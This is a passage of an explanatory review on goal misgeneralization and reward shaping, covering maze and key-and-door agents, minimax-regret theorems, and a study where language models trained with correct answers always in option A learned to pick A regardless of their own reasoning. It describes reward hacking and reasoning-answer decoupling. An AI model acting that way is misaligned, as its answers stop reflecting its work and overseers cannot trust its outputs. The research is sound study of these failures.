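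All of these studies measure success, but the success rate is the same whether a driving agent fails on a new route because it is pursuing its lane-keeping reward or because it has lost its skill.

### Goals that outlast the reward

Some training schedules remove the shaping terms before training ends. In their cabinet experiments, for example, Wu and colleagues switched from a dense reward to the task reward. Whether this also removes a goal the policy learned from those terms depends on how long goals learned early in training last.

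Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They then trained 96 of them again with a second goal object, usually different from the first. Finally, they tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first.

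An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red but produced only a weak preference for crosses.

They explain both effects with a simple model. Each feature has a score, and an object's score is the sum of its features' scores. Training raises the scores of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed target, then stops. The table shows the result for a simplified case in which the target is 1, all scores start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn.

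| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the preference for blue diamonds persists because nothing in the second stage counteracts it. In the third row, red already supplies half of the target, so the cross has less left to supply. If shaping terms work like this, a policy that has learned to pursue a term may keep doing so after the term is removed, and may learn less about the task itself.

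The full model predicted the agents' choices with an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing. The error rose to 0.204 when the model used only the last stage of training, but only to 0.153 when it left out the order of the stages. The order therefore had a real but fairly small effect. In these experiments, the first goal was a separate object rather than a step towards the second, and each agent came from a single training run.

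These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent relied more on colour. Both studies used the same algorithm and networks designed for images, so which proxy an agent learns seems to depend on details that are hard to foresee.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse schedule in *From Sparse to Dense*, starting agents with a sparse reward and adding potential-based shaping later. These agents succeeded more often than agents given only one kind of reward or both in the opposite order. If early goals persist, starting with the task reward might also keep agents from adopting a shaping term as their goal, but the experiments measured success and did not test this.

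### Rare situations and minimax regret

The CoinRun result suggests a general remedy of training in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how many such situations a policy needs. They call a level (one layout) non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than an amount C of the true return.

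In the key-and-door task, only rooms with an open door distinguish "fetch the key, then go to the goal" from "go to the goal". Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training rooms have an open door. A policy that fetches the key in those rooms and behaves perfectly in all others has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within that margin, it may stop at this policy.

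Their first theorem generalizes this. Let α and β be the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, respectively. If training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then some policy meets that standard in training but pursues the proxy in deployment, where its true return is more than βC below the best. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training will find it depends on the network and the algorithm.

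The second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − the policy's return in that level

Minimax training aims to minimise the policy's worst-case regret rather than maximise its average return. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. By the theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, one policy could behave perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average in any mix.

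Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a world with keys and chests. In the third, a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. Together with the 2% from CoinRun, these results show that the safe share varies by task.

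Regret-based training usually did better. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method generalized correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, because the adversaries chose these levels far more often than they occurred in the mix. The most flexible adversary also edited levels to create similar ones. When given the exact best return for each level, it prevented the failure in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels.

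Without the exact best return, the adversary had to estimate it, and used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. This estimate failed in keys and chests. Levels with many keys have few chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret of these levels and selected them too rarely, although the agent needed them most. Its agents did worse than agents trained on random levels.

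Both theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, and a shaping term can make it incorrect. Suppose fetching the key in an open-door room uses a tenth of the allowed steps. The detour then reduces the task reward by 0.09. If the program also gives 0.2 for the first key, the detour raises the total reward by 0.11, so a policy that walks straight to the goal has a regret of 0.11. The adversary would choose more open-door rooms until the agent learned to fetch the useless key. With a potential-based bonus, the detour would still reduce the total reward by 0.09, ignoring discounting, because the bonus is subtracted at the end of the episode.

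Adding more varied levels can remedy goal misgeneralization, but a key bonus that does no harm while every door is locked can stop this from working. A designer therefore needs to check how the reward program ranks behaviour in the new levels before adding them.

### A correct reward for a language model

The same failure occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,266 questions, rewarding correct answers. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were still accurate, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A.

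The models were tested on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. The table shows two of the models that changed most.

| Model | Position of correct answers in training | Accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Mixed | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mixed | 82% | 26% |
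| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Always A | 31% | 94% |

The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but size did not reliably protect a model from changing. The Llama model changed too, although it was larger than several of the Qwen models that changed.

To check whether accuracy near 25% meant that a model had lost its mathematical skill, Mishra and colleagues compared each model's written reasoning with the option it chose. They found that some of the skill had survived but the final choice no longer depended on it. In one example, the model correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, an AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of answers after the biased training, compared with 6% after the mixed training. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number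 at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the smaller Qwen model in the table chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after mixed training. Given a choice of careers, it chose killing people for money over honest work in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with mixed positions, two of the model's three versions still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

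"Choose A" is a simple proxy that was perfectly correlated in training, and no term in the reward mentions it. Someone reading the reward code would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in how the questions were arranged. The reward did include a separate term for correct formatting, but both groups of models received it, so the study cannot show whether extra terms make such proxies more or less likely.

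### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have varied the number or type of shaping terms and then tested which goal the policy learned. The key-and-door task would suit such an experiment, because it is small enough for researchers to calculate the best policy in every room. They could train three groups of agents:

- **Sparse:** the task reward alone.
- **Potential-based:** the task reward plus a potential that rises when the agent holds the key, opens the door or gets closer to the goal.
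- **Many-term:** the task reward plus small ordinary bonuses for the same three things.

The bonuses would have to be small enough that the direct route to the goal remains the best policy in every test room. Any detour would then lower the agent's score under its own reward program, so a flaw in the program could not explain it. Programs written by language models could form a fourth group if they passed the same check.

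All the groups need to learn the task equally well. The agents could start in 5×5 rooms, where Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded almost every time when trained on the sparse reward alone, and then move to larger rooms. Shaped agents may learn the task sooner and then spend longer practicing it, so the researchers should compare the groups both after the same amount of training and at the same success rate.

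Each test room would separate one shaping term from the task. A matching room without the temptation to pursue that term would test whether the agent can still reach the goal.

| Term | Test room | Sign that the agent pursues the term | Skill check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | The door is open and the key is off the direct route | It fetches the key first | The same room without the key |
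| Opening the door | A gap in the wall offers a shorter route | It unlocks the door anyway | The same room with a wall in place of the door |
| Being close to the goal | A dead end lies next to the goal, behind a wall | It stays in the dead end | The same room with the dead end blocked |

If an agent walks to the goal when the room has no key but fetches the key when there is one, it knows how to reach the goal but is using that skill for something else. The researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss counts as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the usual formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but doesn't specify how low. Regret would provide a clear scale, since the best return in each room is known.

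The experiment should then vary the share of training rooms with open doors, for example 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and add similar rooms for the other two terms. If shaping terms make proxy goals more likely, the many-term group will need a larger share of these rooms than the sparse group before its agents stop fetching useless keys, and a smaller share if the terms help rule proxies out. The potential-based group has the same optimal policies as the sparse group, so it would show whether any effect comes from the frequent signal itself. If all three groups need about the same share, designers would do better to vary the rooms than to adjust the number of terms.

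Such a study would need many training runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the experiment with the yellow line and found that about one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way. With ten runs, a study would miss an agent that rare 98% of the time, and it would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Estimating the average effect would take far fewer runs. However, the fourth group would need many different programs as well as repeated runs of each, because Wang and colleagues found that most of the variation in success came from the choice of program.
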